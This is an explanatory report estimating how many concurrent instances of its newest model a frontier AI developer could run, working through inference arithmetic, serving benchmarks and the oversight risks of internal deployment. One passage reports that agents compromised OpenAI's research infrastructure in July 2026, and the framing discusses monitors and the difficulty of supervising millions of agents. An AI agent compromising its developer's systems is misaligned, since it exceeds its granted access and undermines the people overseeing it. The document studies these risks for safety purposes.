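# How many copies of its own model a frontier AI developer could run at once, and what that means for the risks of internal use

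## What counts as a copy, and why the number matters

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their engineers and researchers give coding and research tasks to the newest model, sometimes before the public can use it, and one person may run several sessions at once. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents in the company's research organization were working more hours than the humans by mid-August 2026.

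The number of such sessions a company could run depends partly on its chips. It matters for safety because people can supervise a few dozen agents roughly as they would supervise junior colleagues, but nobody can supervise a few million that way.

### One set of weights, many sessions

Developers mostly run copies of a model without duplicating the whole model. A language model consists of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At one byte each, they would fill the memory of twenty H100s, the Nvidia chip that the industry commonly uses as a standard for comparison. So a developer spreads the weights over a group of linked chips. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system, for example, links 72 chips.

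One stored set of weights serves many instances at once, because loading a separate set for each user would be very wasteful. An instance is one running session of the model with its own context, meaning the text that the session has taken in and produced so far. All instances have the same weights and differ only in their contexts. A large company does load the weights again on each group of chips, but there are far fewer of these literal duplicates than there are instances. When people ask how many copies a developer could run, they mean instances.

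An agent is an instance that works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results, with little human input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the text file that introduces a piece of software. Codex, an ordinary program on the user's computer, adds the request to the end of a prompt that already holds general instructions, a list of tools the model may call and a note of which folders it may write to. It sends the whole prompt to the model, which returns a request to run a command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, adds the file's contents to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The model might then return an edit to the file or another command. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a message telling the user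 that the diagram is in place.

In this arrangement the model only produces text, and the program around it carries out the actions. That gives a developer a natural place to put a monitor, which is an automated system, usually another model, that reads what agents do and flags suspect behaviour.

The prompt also grows with every round, and this growth drives the computation and memory an instance needs. Models handle text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Each round of the loop has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the input all at once. In decode, they generate the output one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. The chips keep intermediate results for all the text so far, so that they don't have to reprocess it for every token. These results are stored in the KV cache (named for "key" and "value", the two kinds of result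 it holds), which serves as the working memory of one instance. When Codex sends its prompt for the second time, only the README's contents are new, so a server that has kept the cache needs to prefill only those. Bolin describes how the Codex team works to preserve this saving. Changing the list of tools mid-session, for example, can force the server to recompute almost everything.

The KV cache grows with the length of the context, and agents' contexts are long. *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a hardware benchmark for which the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded real coding sessions. The inputs range from about 5,000 tokens to about 131,000 (the length of a novel), with a mean near 27,000 (some 20,000 words).

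Weights and KV caches both sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to an AI chip. The weights take up a fixed amount and each instance's KV cache takes up more, so the space left after the weights limits how many instances a group of chips can serve. The number served in the same step is the batch size. In each decode step, the chips read the weights from memory and produce a token for every instance in the batch, so all the instances share one read. A bigger batch gets more total work out of the hardware, but each instance runs more slowly. The number of copies that fit on a chip therefore depends on how fast the copies must run.

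Waiting also complicates the count, because concurrent instances are all those open at the same moment, including any waiting for a tool to finish. In the Artificial Analysis benchmark, each simulated agent stays active for the whole test and pauses after a tool call for up to five seconds, with a median of about one. But a research agent that starts an experiment may wait for hours, and the server doesn't need to keep its KV cache in fast memory all that time. A company could therefore have many more sessions open than its chips are serving, and any figure for concurrent instances depends on an assumption about how long agents sit idle. A smaller ambiguity is whether to include subagents launched by other agents, as OpenAI does when it counts the agents a researcher is running.

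### Use inside the company

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not the public can use it too. It can start before public release, since a model can do useful work for its developer before anyone has decided to sell it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, points out that many developers' safety policies centred on tests before public release, and compares these with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Such tests suit products whose main risk falls on the customer, but they fit badly where a model could do damage during the weeks or months when only its developer is using it.

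Agents also differ in what they can access. A customer's agent typically works on the customer's files, while an agent inside the developer may work on the code that trains the next model and run experiments on the company's own chips. At OpenAI, agents write research infrastructure code, monitor training runs and troubleshoot researchers' failed experiments, well enough that one team has stopped holding its help sessions. Agents with this access can also do damage. In July 2026 the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on. In August, because of early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it required staff to run that model in higher-security research environments.

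Outsiders know these things because OpenAI chose to publish them, and they still have to guess at a good deal. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noticed that the median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents, after weeks at around $150 a day, had climbed to roughly $600 a day by late August. His "best guess" was that spending rose because staff had gained access in late July to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026). He may well be right, but a well-informed observer had to infer from spending data when the company began using its most powerful system.

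### The calculation

The number of copies comes from a short formula:

**concurrent instances = chips × share given to agents × instances per chip at a chosen speed**

To use invented round numbers, a developer with 500,000 chips that gives a fifth of them to internal agents, at ten instances per chip, could run a million instances at once. If it ran the agents faster, and each chip could then run only two instances, the same hardware would run 200,000.

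*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses the same structure for the world's projected chip supply, multiplying the number of chips by the number of concurrent agents each could run. It defines an agent as one continuously running session. A calculation for a single developer's internal use also needs the middle term, because training runs, experiments and paying customers all compete for the same chips. Monitors compete for them too, since they are usually models themselves.

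The first term needs a unit, since a large developer owns several generations of chip. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one H100 chip. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI development scenario AI 2027, puts this at about 15,800 points of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That equals nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The unit suits training better than running agents, which depends heavily on how quickly a chip can move data in and out of memory. AI 2027 switches to memory bandwidth when it estimates how many research agents a company could run. Two developers with equal H100e totals might therefore be able to run quite different numbers of copies.

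A count of instances also doesn't measure labour. To compare agents with human workers, OpenAI uses the agent-workday, which is eight hours of agent running time. An instance that runs continuously supplies three agent-workdays a day, or 21 a week, while a full-time employee works five days a week. Each such instance therefore runs for as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees work, a ratio that Li and Bye's comparisons also imply. This ratio compares only hours. An agent may write many times faster than a person, but it may also spend hours on useless work.

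### Where the question came from

People first became interested in the number of copies because training a language model takes far more computation than running it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training text, while running the finished model takes about two per weight for every token it processes. The computation used to train a model could therefore run it on about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so the same amount of computation would let them process about 45 trillion. One instance writing 40 tokens a second would take about 36,000 years to produce that many. The rule ignores memory and the extra computation that long contexts require, both of which matter a great deal for agents, but no plausible correction makes the number of copies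 small.

In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky estimated that, on certain assumptions, whoever created the first human-level AI system could use the computing power that created it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), the forum user devrandom worked from actual hardware. Meta had trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on a cluster of about 24,000 chips. If each chip can produce 2,000 tokens a second in total and each instance needs 40, a chip can run 50 instances and the cluster can run 1.2 million. Karnofsky's figure is more than a hundred times larger because it concerns a hypothetical system with an enormous training budget. The weakness of devrandom's figure is that it applies the ratios of a fairly small model to one as capable as a human.

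Both arguments apply especially to internal deployment, because when training ends, the developer has a large cluster with nothing to train and a new model that nobody outside the company can use.

The best-known version comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines "powerful AI" partly by the condition that the resources used to train the model could "run millions of instances of it". The instances would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together, and Amodei expected clusters to be large enough by about 2027. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, repeats the definition word for word. The definition describes a future system, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and is not a measurement of what any company could run. It also assumes that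 the instances would be both numerous and fast, although on a given set of chips a developer has to run fewer instances to make each one faster.

Copies of a model differ from a human workforce because their weights are identical. According to devrandom, this is an advantage because the developer can apply an improvement to every copy at once. Commenters on the post replied that identical copies might also share blind spots. If they do, a fault that would be one employee's bad habit in a human workforce could be present in every session the company has open. This raises the questions of how many instances of its newest model a developer could run at once, and whether its staff and monitors could oversee that many.

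## How one rack of chips serves many copies at once

The number of instances per chip is the hardest part of the formula for concurrent instances to estimate. It depends on the model's design, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish. Outsiders therefore calculate it for open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, and have to assume that closed models are not too different.

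The most useful calculation is in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It models Kimi K2.6 running on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips with links fast enough for them to work as one machine. Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights. In May 2026 it was the most capable open model on Epoch's index, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August.

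Epoch's inputs give 300 to 2,900 instances per rack, or about 4 to 40 per chip, if each instance has 128,000 tokens of context and writes 35 tokens a second. Epoch takes that speed as roughly the slowest that users find acceptable. Where a developer falls in that range depends mostly on how fast the rack can move data out of memory and whether it has to reprocess each agent's whole context at every turn.

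### Computation and data movement

A chip that runs a language model does arithmetic, and it also moves numbers from HBM to the circuits that do the arithmetic. It can do both at once, so Epoch takes the time for a step to be whichever is longer:

**step time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)**

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can leave HBM. For the whole GB200 rack it is 576 terabytes (TB) a second.

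For every token, the chips multiply by each weight in use and add up the results, which makes two operations per weight. There is a second cost for attention, the part of the model that relates a token to the earlier ones:

**operations per token = 2 × weights in use + 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers**

Layers are the successive stages of the model, and heads are the attention calculations that run side by side within a layer. Keys and values are the lists of numbers stored in the KV cache. The first part of the formula is the same for every token, while the second grows with the length of the context.

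In prefill, the rack does this arithmetic for thousands of tokens but reads the weights only once. With an 8,000-token prompt, Epoch's formulas give about 1 millisecond of arithmetic for each instance in the batch. Reading the 500 gigabytes (GB) of weights takes 0.9 milliseconds for the whole batch. Ten instances therefore need about 10 milliseconds of arithmetic but still only 0.9 milliseconds of reading, so computation limits the speed of prefill.

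Decode, by contrast, is limited by memory bandwidth, because the rack has to read the weights again for every token. To write 1,000 tokens, a busy rack spends about 870 milliseconds reading weights, even at full bandwidth. Multiplying by those weights takes only about a tenth of a millisecond for each instance, so most of the rack's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

### Sharing one read among many instances

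Batching puts that idle capacity to work. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, an earlier Epoch paper, derives how far it can go in the simplest case, a model that uses all its weights for every token and has short contexts. Reading the weights takes the same time for any batch, while the arithmetic grows with each added instance. The two times are equal when

**batch size = bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)**

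An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and read 3.3 TB a second, so this batch size is about 300. Take the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 at one byte per weight. One H100 needs 21 milliseconds to read the weights, which allows about 47 tokens a second. A single instance would get 47 tokens a second, and so would each of 300 instances, for a total of 14,000. Up to that point, extra copies cost nothing in speed. (This ignores the KV caches, for which the chip would have hardly any room left.)

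Most large open models, including Kimi K2.6, complicate this because they are mixture-of-experts models. Much of each layer is divided into blocks of weights called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V3, which preceded the V4 series, each token goes through 8 of 256 experts plus one that every token uses, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion.

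This design cuts the arithmetic about thirtyfold for Kimi K2.6, but it saves much less data movement, because different instances need different experts. Erdil gives the expected share of experts that a batch of *b* tokens needs as 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)^*b*, where *s* is the number of experts divided by the number each token uses. With 8 experts out of 256, *s* is 32. One instance needs 3% of the experts, a batch of 32 needs 64%, and a batch of 100 needs 96%. A busy rack therefore reads nearly all the weights at every step, and the batch must be about thirty times larger than it would be without this design before the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. As a result, mixture-of-experts models are cheap to run only if a developer runs a great many instances together.

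They also depend on fast links between chips. The experts sit on different chips, so in every layer each token has to travel to its experts and the results have to travel back. Zhao and colleagues calculated how long this takes for DeepSeek-V3. Over network links of 50 GB a second, the travel alone would take 14.8 milliseconds per token, capping each instance at 67 tokens a second. Over the 900 GB-a-second links inside a GB200 rack, the cap would be around 1,200. Both figures are theoretical best cases, and real contexts add other delays, but the difference between them is why a rack makes a better unit than a single chip or an eight-chip server.

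### The cache that instances can't share

The chips also have to read each instance's KV cache for every new token, and a bigger batch doesn't spread this cost at all. The size of the cache follows from a short formula:

**cache per token = values kept per layer × layers × bytes per value**

Erdil uses the example of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights. Its cache takes about 360 kilobytes (KB) per token, so an instance with 100,000 tokens of context has to read 36 GB for every token it writes. The weights take 244 GB. When a batch has more than about seven instances, the chips read more data from the caches than from the weights.

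Developers have therefore found ways to shrink the cache. DeepSeek-V3 uses a method called multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed list of numbers per layer instead of separate keys and values for each head. Zhao and colleagues put its cache at 70 KB per token (576 values in each of 61 layers, at two bytes per value), compared with 516 KB for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Kimi K2.6 uses the same method, but Epoch assumes one byte per value, which halves the cache to 35 KB per token.

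Compression adds arithmetic, because the chips have to do attention on the longer compressed lists. This is usually worthwhile in decode, where arithmetic capacity would otherwise sit idle. Erdil warns that once contexts pass about ten thousand tokens, such models can hit the limit of the chips' arithmetic capacity before the limit of their memory bandwidth. In Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 on the GB200 rack, reading memory still takes longer than the arithmetic.

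Caches have kept shrinking since. At a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs a tenth as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, according to DeepSeek's paper on the V4 models. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, has a cache that grows with context in only 24 of its 93 layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the size of that cache at 22.9 GiB per million tokens, at two bytes per value. At one byte per value, it would be about 12 KB per token, a third of Kimi K2.6's.

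*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on a model it released in September, gives the smallest figure, 890 bytes per token for the part of the cache that grows with the context. DeepSeek achieved this by sharing one cache among several layers and storing the values in four bits. For 128,000 tokens, that part takes up about 114 MB, against 4.5 GB for Kimi K2.6. The model also attends to only a limited number of entries at each layer, so the chips don't have to read the whole cache for every token. If a frontier developer has something similar, memory may hardly limit the number of copies, and computation and the links between chips would probably be the main limits instead.

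### Kimi K2.6 at 128,000 tokens

The following counts are arithmetic from Epoch's inputs. Epoch itself reports the long-context result in tokens per second.

**Memory capacity.** The rack has 13.4 TB of HBM. A trillion weights at half a byte each take up 0.5 TB, which leaves 12.9 TB for caches. One instance's cache is 128,000 × 35 KB, or about 4.5 GB, so about 2,900 fit.

Memory bandwidth limits how many instances a rack can run at once. At 35 tokens a second, each step can last at most 28.6 milliseconds, and in that time the rack has to read the weights and every cache in the batch. At its rated 576 TB a second, the rack could read its entire memory in 23 milliseconds, so in theory it could just about run all 2,900 instances. Measured performance is much lower. Epoch estimates that a rack achieves 30% of its rated bandwidth and loses 5 milliseconds per step to fixed delays. That leaves 23.6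 milliseconds to read data at 173 TB a second, which is enough time to read 4.1 TB. The weights take up 0.5 TB of that, leaving 3.6 TB for caches, enough for about 800 instances.

So bandwidth is the limit, and about 70% of the memory stays empty. A developer that accepted slow agents could fill the memory with 2,900 instances, but each would generate only about 12 tokens a second.

The 30% accounts for most of the difference between 2,900 and 800. It comes from a model that Epoch AI fitted to InferenceX, a public collection of serving benchmarks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. These benchmarks cover a very wide range of conditions. For the DeepSeek R1 model on Nvidia's B300 chip, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* lists 1,779 tokens a second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens a second, and a peak of 15,868 across all the settings tried.

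For each of 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design as K2.6, Epoch predicted the wait for the first token and the time per token after that. It then adjusted three numbers to minimize the typical error. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with the 5-millisecond delay added. Without these corrections, the theory overestimated measured performance fivefold on average, though by less in the runs with the highest throughput.

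The 30% is lower than Epoch expected. It reflects the time spent moving data between chips as well as memory bandwidth, because Epoch didn't model that movement. The largest Kimi run also used far fewer than 72 chips, so the result for a full rack is an extrapolation. Erdil models communication between chips separately and assumes that memory reaches 75% of its rated bandwidth, which gives about 2,200 instances by the same arithmetic.

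Better software can also raise throughput on the same hardware. The open-source serving project vLLM reports 2,200 tokens a second per Nvidia H200 chip for DeepSeek's model, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests. A frontier developer with its own serving engineers probably gets more than 30% out of its racks, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

### Fitting prefill in

The figure of 800 also assumes that every instance's cache is already in memory and that the rack only decodes. In practice, the rack also has to process new input.

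In chunked prefill, a server cuts a new prompt into pieces and processes one piece during each decode step, using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A batch then takes as long as its total computation or its total data movement, whichever is longer, counting both prefill and decode. Epoch AI applied this to requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, on hardware running at its full rated speed. Up to about 870 instances, data movement takes longer, and each added instance raises the rack's total output. Beyond that, computation takes longer, and the rack can accept more instances but its total output stops rising. With 25,000 input tokens, computation becomes the limit at 130 instances, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

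After calibration, Epoch estimates that one GB200 rack produces 400,000 tokens a second for the 8,000-token requests, enough for about 11,400 instances at 35 tokens a second each. Epoch then scaled up to the roughly 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025. Dividing Epoch's totals by 48,000 racks and by 35 tokens a second gives the third column below. The last column repeats the bandwidth calculation for a GB200 rack that keeps every cache in memory.

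| Context (tokens) | Epoch's total output, tokens per second | Instances per rack if each request starts afresh | Instances per rack if caches stay in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 11,900 | 12,800 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3,600 | 4,100 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 300 | 800 |

The two columns are close for short contexts but far apart for long ones. Epoch's totals also include the speed-up from speculative decoding (described below), which the last column leaves out, and they average in the more powerful GB300 racks. The real loss from starting afresh is therefore larger than the gap between the columns.

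The figure of 300 is low because Epoch, for simplicity, treated every request as a single turn, in which an instance reads 128,000 tokens, writes 1,000, and finishes. For 8,000 tokens of input, the millisecond of arithmetic is roughly 0.7 for the weights and 0.3 for attention. With sixteen times as much input, the arithmetic for the weights grows 16-fold and the arithmetic for attention grows 256-fold, so a single prefill occupies the entire rack for about a tenth of a second. Writing 1,000 tokens at 35 a second takes 29 seconds, so 300 instances would start about ten prefills every second, which uses roughly all the arithmetic the rack can do. On these assumptions, arithmetic limits the number of instances, and bandwidth hardly matters.

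Agents, by contrast, add only a little text each turn. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Peking University, Tsinghua University and DeepSeek, reports on recorded sessions of coding agents. On average, a session had 157 rounds and a context of 32,700 tokens, but each round added only 429 tokens. A server that had kept the cache could reuse it for 98.7% of the context. Over such a session, the server would prefill about 67,000 tokens with reuse and about 5 million without it.

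For internal agents, then, 800 is a better guide than 300, provided that the developer has somewhere to keep the caches.

### Where the caches go between turns

While an agent waits for a tool, a server can move the agent's cache to ordinary memory or solid-state drives and load it back when the tool finishes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that DeepSeek's server software keeps the main part of each cache for at least 72 hours. An agent could start an experiment on Monday, wait until Wednesday, and carry on without prefilling the whole context again.

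Loading the caches back can also become a bottleneck. In the systems that Wu and colleagues describe, a server with eight chips has a storage link of up to 400 gigabits (50 GB) a second, which could load about eleven of Kimi K2.6's 128,000-token caches a second. They found that chips sat idle during agent work while waiting for caches. Their system, DualPath, uses the storage links of servers with spare capacity, and raised throughput by up to 1.87 times. They also note that the ratio of data-transfer speed to computing speed fell by a factor of 14 from Nvidia's Ampere chips to its Blackwell chips (the generation in the GB200). If that continues, a developer's racks may spend more time waiting for agents' caches, and a count based only on HBM will be too high.

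### Separate chips for prefill and decode

With chunked prefill, a long prompt can slow down the instances that share its steps. Many operators assign prefill and decode to different chips instead. The prefill chips process the input and send the finished cache over the network to the decode chips, which write the output. An operator can then choose a different batch size and number of chips for each stage. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut* reports that, according to Nvidia, the split helped raise performance per chip by nearly 50% in one benchmark.

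Only some of a developer's chips therefore hold running instances at any moment. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) gives enough data to show how many, covering 24 hours of DeepSeek's public service in February 2025. An average of about 227 servers, each with eight H800s (a version of the H100 with slower links), processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. The cache supplied 56% of the input. Each output stream ran at 20 to 22 tokens a second.

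The overview also gives throughputs for "each H800" of 73,700 tokens a second for prefill and 14,800 for decode. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the same figures for each H800 server, which must be right, because at those rates the day's input would occupy about 95 servers and its output about 131, almost exactly the 227 in use. So DeepSeek was using about 42% of its servers to process input and the rest to generate output.

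By the same figures, DeepSeek's service was running about 93,000 instances at once, writing 1.9 million tokens a second in total and 21 tokens a second per stream. That is 51 instances for each of its 1,814 chips, which were much weaker than a GB200. The number is high because the streams were slow and the conversations were short, with about 5,000 tokens of cache on average, whereas agents' contexts are several times longer.

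Engineers outside the leading AI companies have come close to this performance with open software. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 96 H100s that handled 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens a second per eight-chip server, in a test with 2,000-token prompts. Frontier developers' own systems are therefore unlikely to be much worse.

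### Guessing several tokens at a time

Speculative decoding gets more than one token out of each read of memory. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one step. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with its own token. The rule for accepting guesses ensures that the output has the same statistical distribution as if the main model had generated every token itself.

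If the main model accepts each guess with probability *α* and the draft model makes *γ* guesses, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per step as (1 − *α*^*γ*) ÷ (1 − *α*). An acceptance rate of 80% and four guesses give about 3 tokens per step. Epoch AI likewise assumes that the best methods triple decoding output for a given batch, but it puts the overall gain at 1.6 to 2 times because the technique doesn't speed up prefill. DeepSeek-V3 has a small built-in module that guesses one extra token. The main model accepts 80 to 90% of these guesses, which Zhao and colleagues say makes generation 1.8 times faster.

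A developer can use this gain to make each agent faster, or to run more agents at the same speed. In the Kimi K2.6 example, 1.8 tokens per step would let each step last 51 milliseconds instead of 28.6 while every instance still got 35 tokens a second. The rack could then read enough caches for about 1,700 instances. With 3 tokens per step, bandwidth would allow about 3,000, but memory would again limit the rack to 2,900. That figure is optimistic because checking guesses takes extra arithmetic and some of the rack's capacity has to go to prefill.

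### A larger model

Frontier models may well be larger than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger because OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for its output, though OpenAI probably also took a bigger profit margin. Closed models released since could be larger still.

At 30% of rated bandwidth, the GB200 rack can read 4.1 TB per step. A model with 3 TB of weights and the same cache per token would leave 1.1 TB for caches, enough for about 240 instances instead of 800. With DeepSeek's 1.8 tokens per step, the number would rise to about 1,100. Without speculative decoding, a model with 5 TB of weights could reach 35 tokens a second on one such rack only if the batch was small enough to leave many experts unread. Otherwise, the developer would have to spread the model over several racks or accept slower agents.

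## How many agents a chip has been measured to run, and what speed costs

Calculations like these depend on how much of a rack's rated bandwidth its software achieves, which outsiders mostly have to guess. Two benchmarks launched since June 2026 remove the need to guess by replaying recorded coding sessions on real hardware and counting how many agents it can serve at a given speed. On Nvidia's GB300 chips, the published counts range from 3 to about 57 agents per chip, depending on the model, the length of the contexts and the speed of each agent. Speed can matter most, since a single agent running at 200 tokens a second can occupy more than a whole chip.

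### How agents differ from chat

Older benchmarks imitated a chat service by sending a server unrelated requests of one fixed size, such as 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. An agent resends its growing context at every turn and usually gets back only a short command or edit. In the sessions that SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* describes, the median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens.

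Nearly all of that input repeats the previous turn. To reuse the KV cache, the server must send each session back to the chips that hold its cache. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* reports a setup in which caches could have supplied 96.0% of the input but supplied only 28.8%, because the software sent sessions to the wrong chips. vLLM (2026) got worse results from moving sessions to less busy chips than from always returning each session to the same one. Many agents came back so soon that their caches were still in fast memory.

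While an agent waits for a test to finish, it generates no tokens and uses no bandwidth, but it may still occupy several gigabytes of HBM that other agents could use.

Agents also launch subagents, often several at once. A subagent that starts with a fresh context has no cache to reuse, so the server must prefill its whole first prompt. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* attributes slow first tokens at high loads to these bursts, because more open sessions mean more subagents starting together.

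### AA-AgentPerf

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced the first of the two benchmarks on June 12. Its recorded sessions, which run up to 200 turns, come from agents that fixed issues in public code repositories. The inputs average about 27,000 tokens, and the median output is about 150 tokens.

At launch, the benchmark tested the DeepSeek V4 Pro model at speed tiers of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. To pass a tier, a system had to reach the target speed on at least three quarters of requests. It also had to deliver the first token within 10, 5 or 3 seconds, depending on the tier, on 95% of requests. The test doubled the number of agents until the system failed, then searched between the last pass and the first failure for the highest number that passed. Vendors could use the same methods as real services, including cache reuse, speculative decoding and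 separate chips for prefill and decode.

Nvidia reports 57.5 concurrent agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a chip from the previous generation. That comes to about 4,100 agents for a rack of 72 GB300s and 11 for a server with eight H200s.

It isn't obvious which tier these numbers belong to. Nvidia labels them "SLO=30" (a service-level objective of 30 tokens a second) and lists the tiers as 30, 100 and 300, which doesn't match Artificial Analysis' list. A second Nvidia post on the same results mentions 20 and 60. Nvidia also gives 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300, while *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) gives 91,507 at 20 tokens a second. Multiplying agents by target speed yields 1.84 million and 1.83 million tokens a second per megawatt, as one would expect from two points on the same curve. So the 57.5 probably comes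 from a version of the lowest tier with a target of 30. At 20 tokens a second, the same chip would run about 86 agents. Callahan's article is a secondary source, though, and its figure could instead reflect later tuning.

The comparison with the H200 needs more caution because Nvidia's engineers tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis did its own H200 setup and warned that a vendor could probably get better performance. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* similarly reports that Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, do badly on another large model partly because nobody has written software tuned to run that model on them. Limited memory is also a real handicap for the H200. Even at half a byte each, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion weights would take up 0.8 TB of the roughly 1.1 TB in an eight-chip H200 server, leaving little for caches.

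Still, tuning is unlikely to close a gap of 41 to 1. On the second benchmark, AgentX, Nvidia found that the GB300 had up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt with the same model. On AA-AgentPerf, the gap per megawatt is about 24 to 1. Yet a GB300 can perform only about two and a half times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H200. If much of a developer's H100e total consists of older chips, that total could therefore greatly overstate how many agents the developer can run.

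Artificial Analysis no longer searches for a maximum number of agents. It now runs fixed numbers of agents on newer models, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and plots total throughput against the speed each agent gets. The most recent counts of agents per chip come from AgentX.

### AgentX

SemiAnalysis launched this benchmark in August with *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). It runs on more than 1,000 chips, and the firm spent over $3 million on the 393 recorded sessions it uses. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* says the sessions came from the firm's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median session has 43 turns, and 44% of sessions include subagents. Contexts reach a million tokens, and more than 95% of the input can come from cache.

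SemiAnalysis removed the text of the sessions but kept their lengths, their timing, and a record of which parts of each prompt repeated earlier text. The benchmark fills in synthetic text and replays the sessions for an hour. As SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* explains, each simulated agent sends its next request only when the work it depends on has finished, so a faster server gets more requests. In speculative decoding, a draft model can't guess synthetic text at a normal rate, so SemiAnalysis imposes an acceptance rate measured on coding tasks.

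vLLM reports its best results for three open models when agents get more than 50 tokens a second. The speeds below are ones that the system met or beat about 90% of the time.

| Model | Weights | Chips | Concurrent agents | Agents per chip | Tokens per second for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 12 GB300s | 256 | 21 | 58 |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | 2 B300s | 24 | 12 | 74 |
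| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 16 GB300s | 48 | 3 | 63 |

The counts per chip include the chips that do prefill. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the AgentX result is 21 agents per chip at 58 tokens a second, and the AA-AgentPerf result is 57.5 agents per chip at about 30 tokens a second. These are reasonably consistent, since AgentX agents run about twice as fast and have much longer contexts.

A model's size is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can run. Kimi K3 has less than twice as many weights as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but a chip runs only a seventh as many agents with it. MiniMax M3 is the smallest of the three but ranks in the middle, though it was measured on a slightly different chip and at a higher speed. The number of agents depends heavily on how a model stores and reads its context and on how much effort engineers have put into serving it, and outsiders know neither for a closed model. At the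 rates in the table, a full rack would run about 1,500 agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 220 with Kimi K3. The earlier calculation of 800 for Kimi K2.6, at 35 tokens a second, falls between them.

AgentX counts only main agents, so 256 agents can mean more than 256 instances when several of them have subagents running. SemiAnalysis also removed the calls that Claude Code makes to a security monitor, so a developer that uses a model to monitor its agents would need more chips than these results imply.

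### What faster agents cost

At low speeds, the number of agents a chip can run is roughly inversely proportional to their speed. If the two AA-AgentPerf figures lie on one curve, slowing the agents from 30 tokens a second to 20 allows about one and a half times as many. At higher speeds, the same percentage increase in speed reduces the number of agents much more.

SemiAnalysis publishes the highest throughput that Blackwell chips have reached at several speeds when running DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX. These totals, which include cached input, can be converted into a rough number of agents. In vLLM's run, each chip handled 83,000 tokens a second for 21 agents, or about 3,900 per agent. Faster agents handle more tokens per second because they finish their turns sooner, so dividing SemiAnalysis's totals by 3,900 gives an upper limit on the number of agents per chip.

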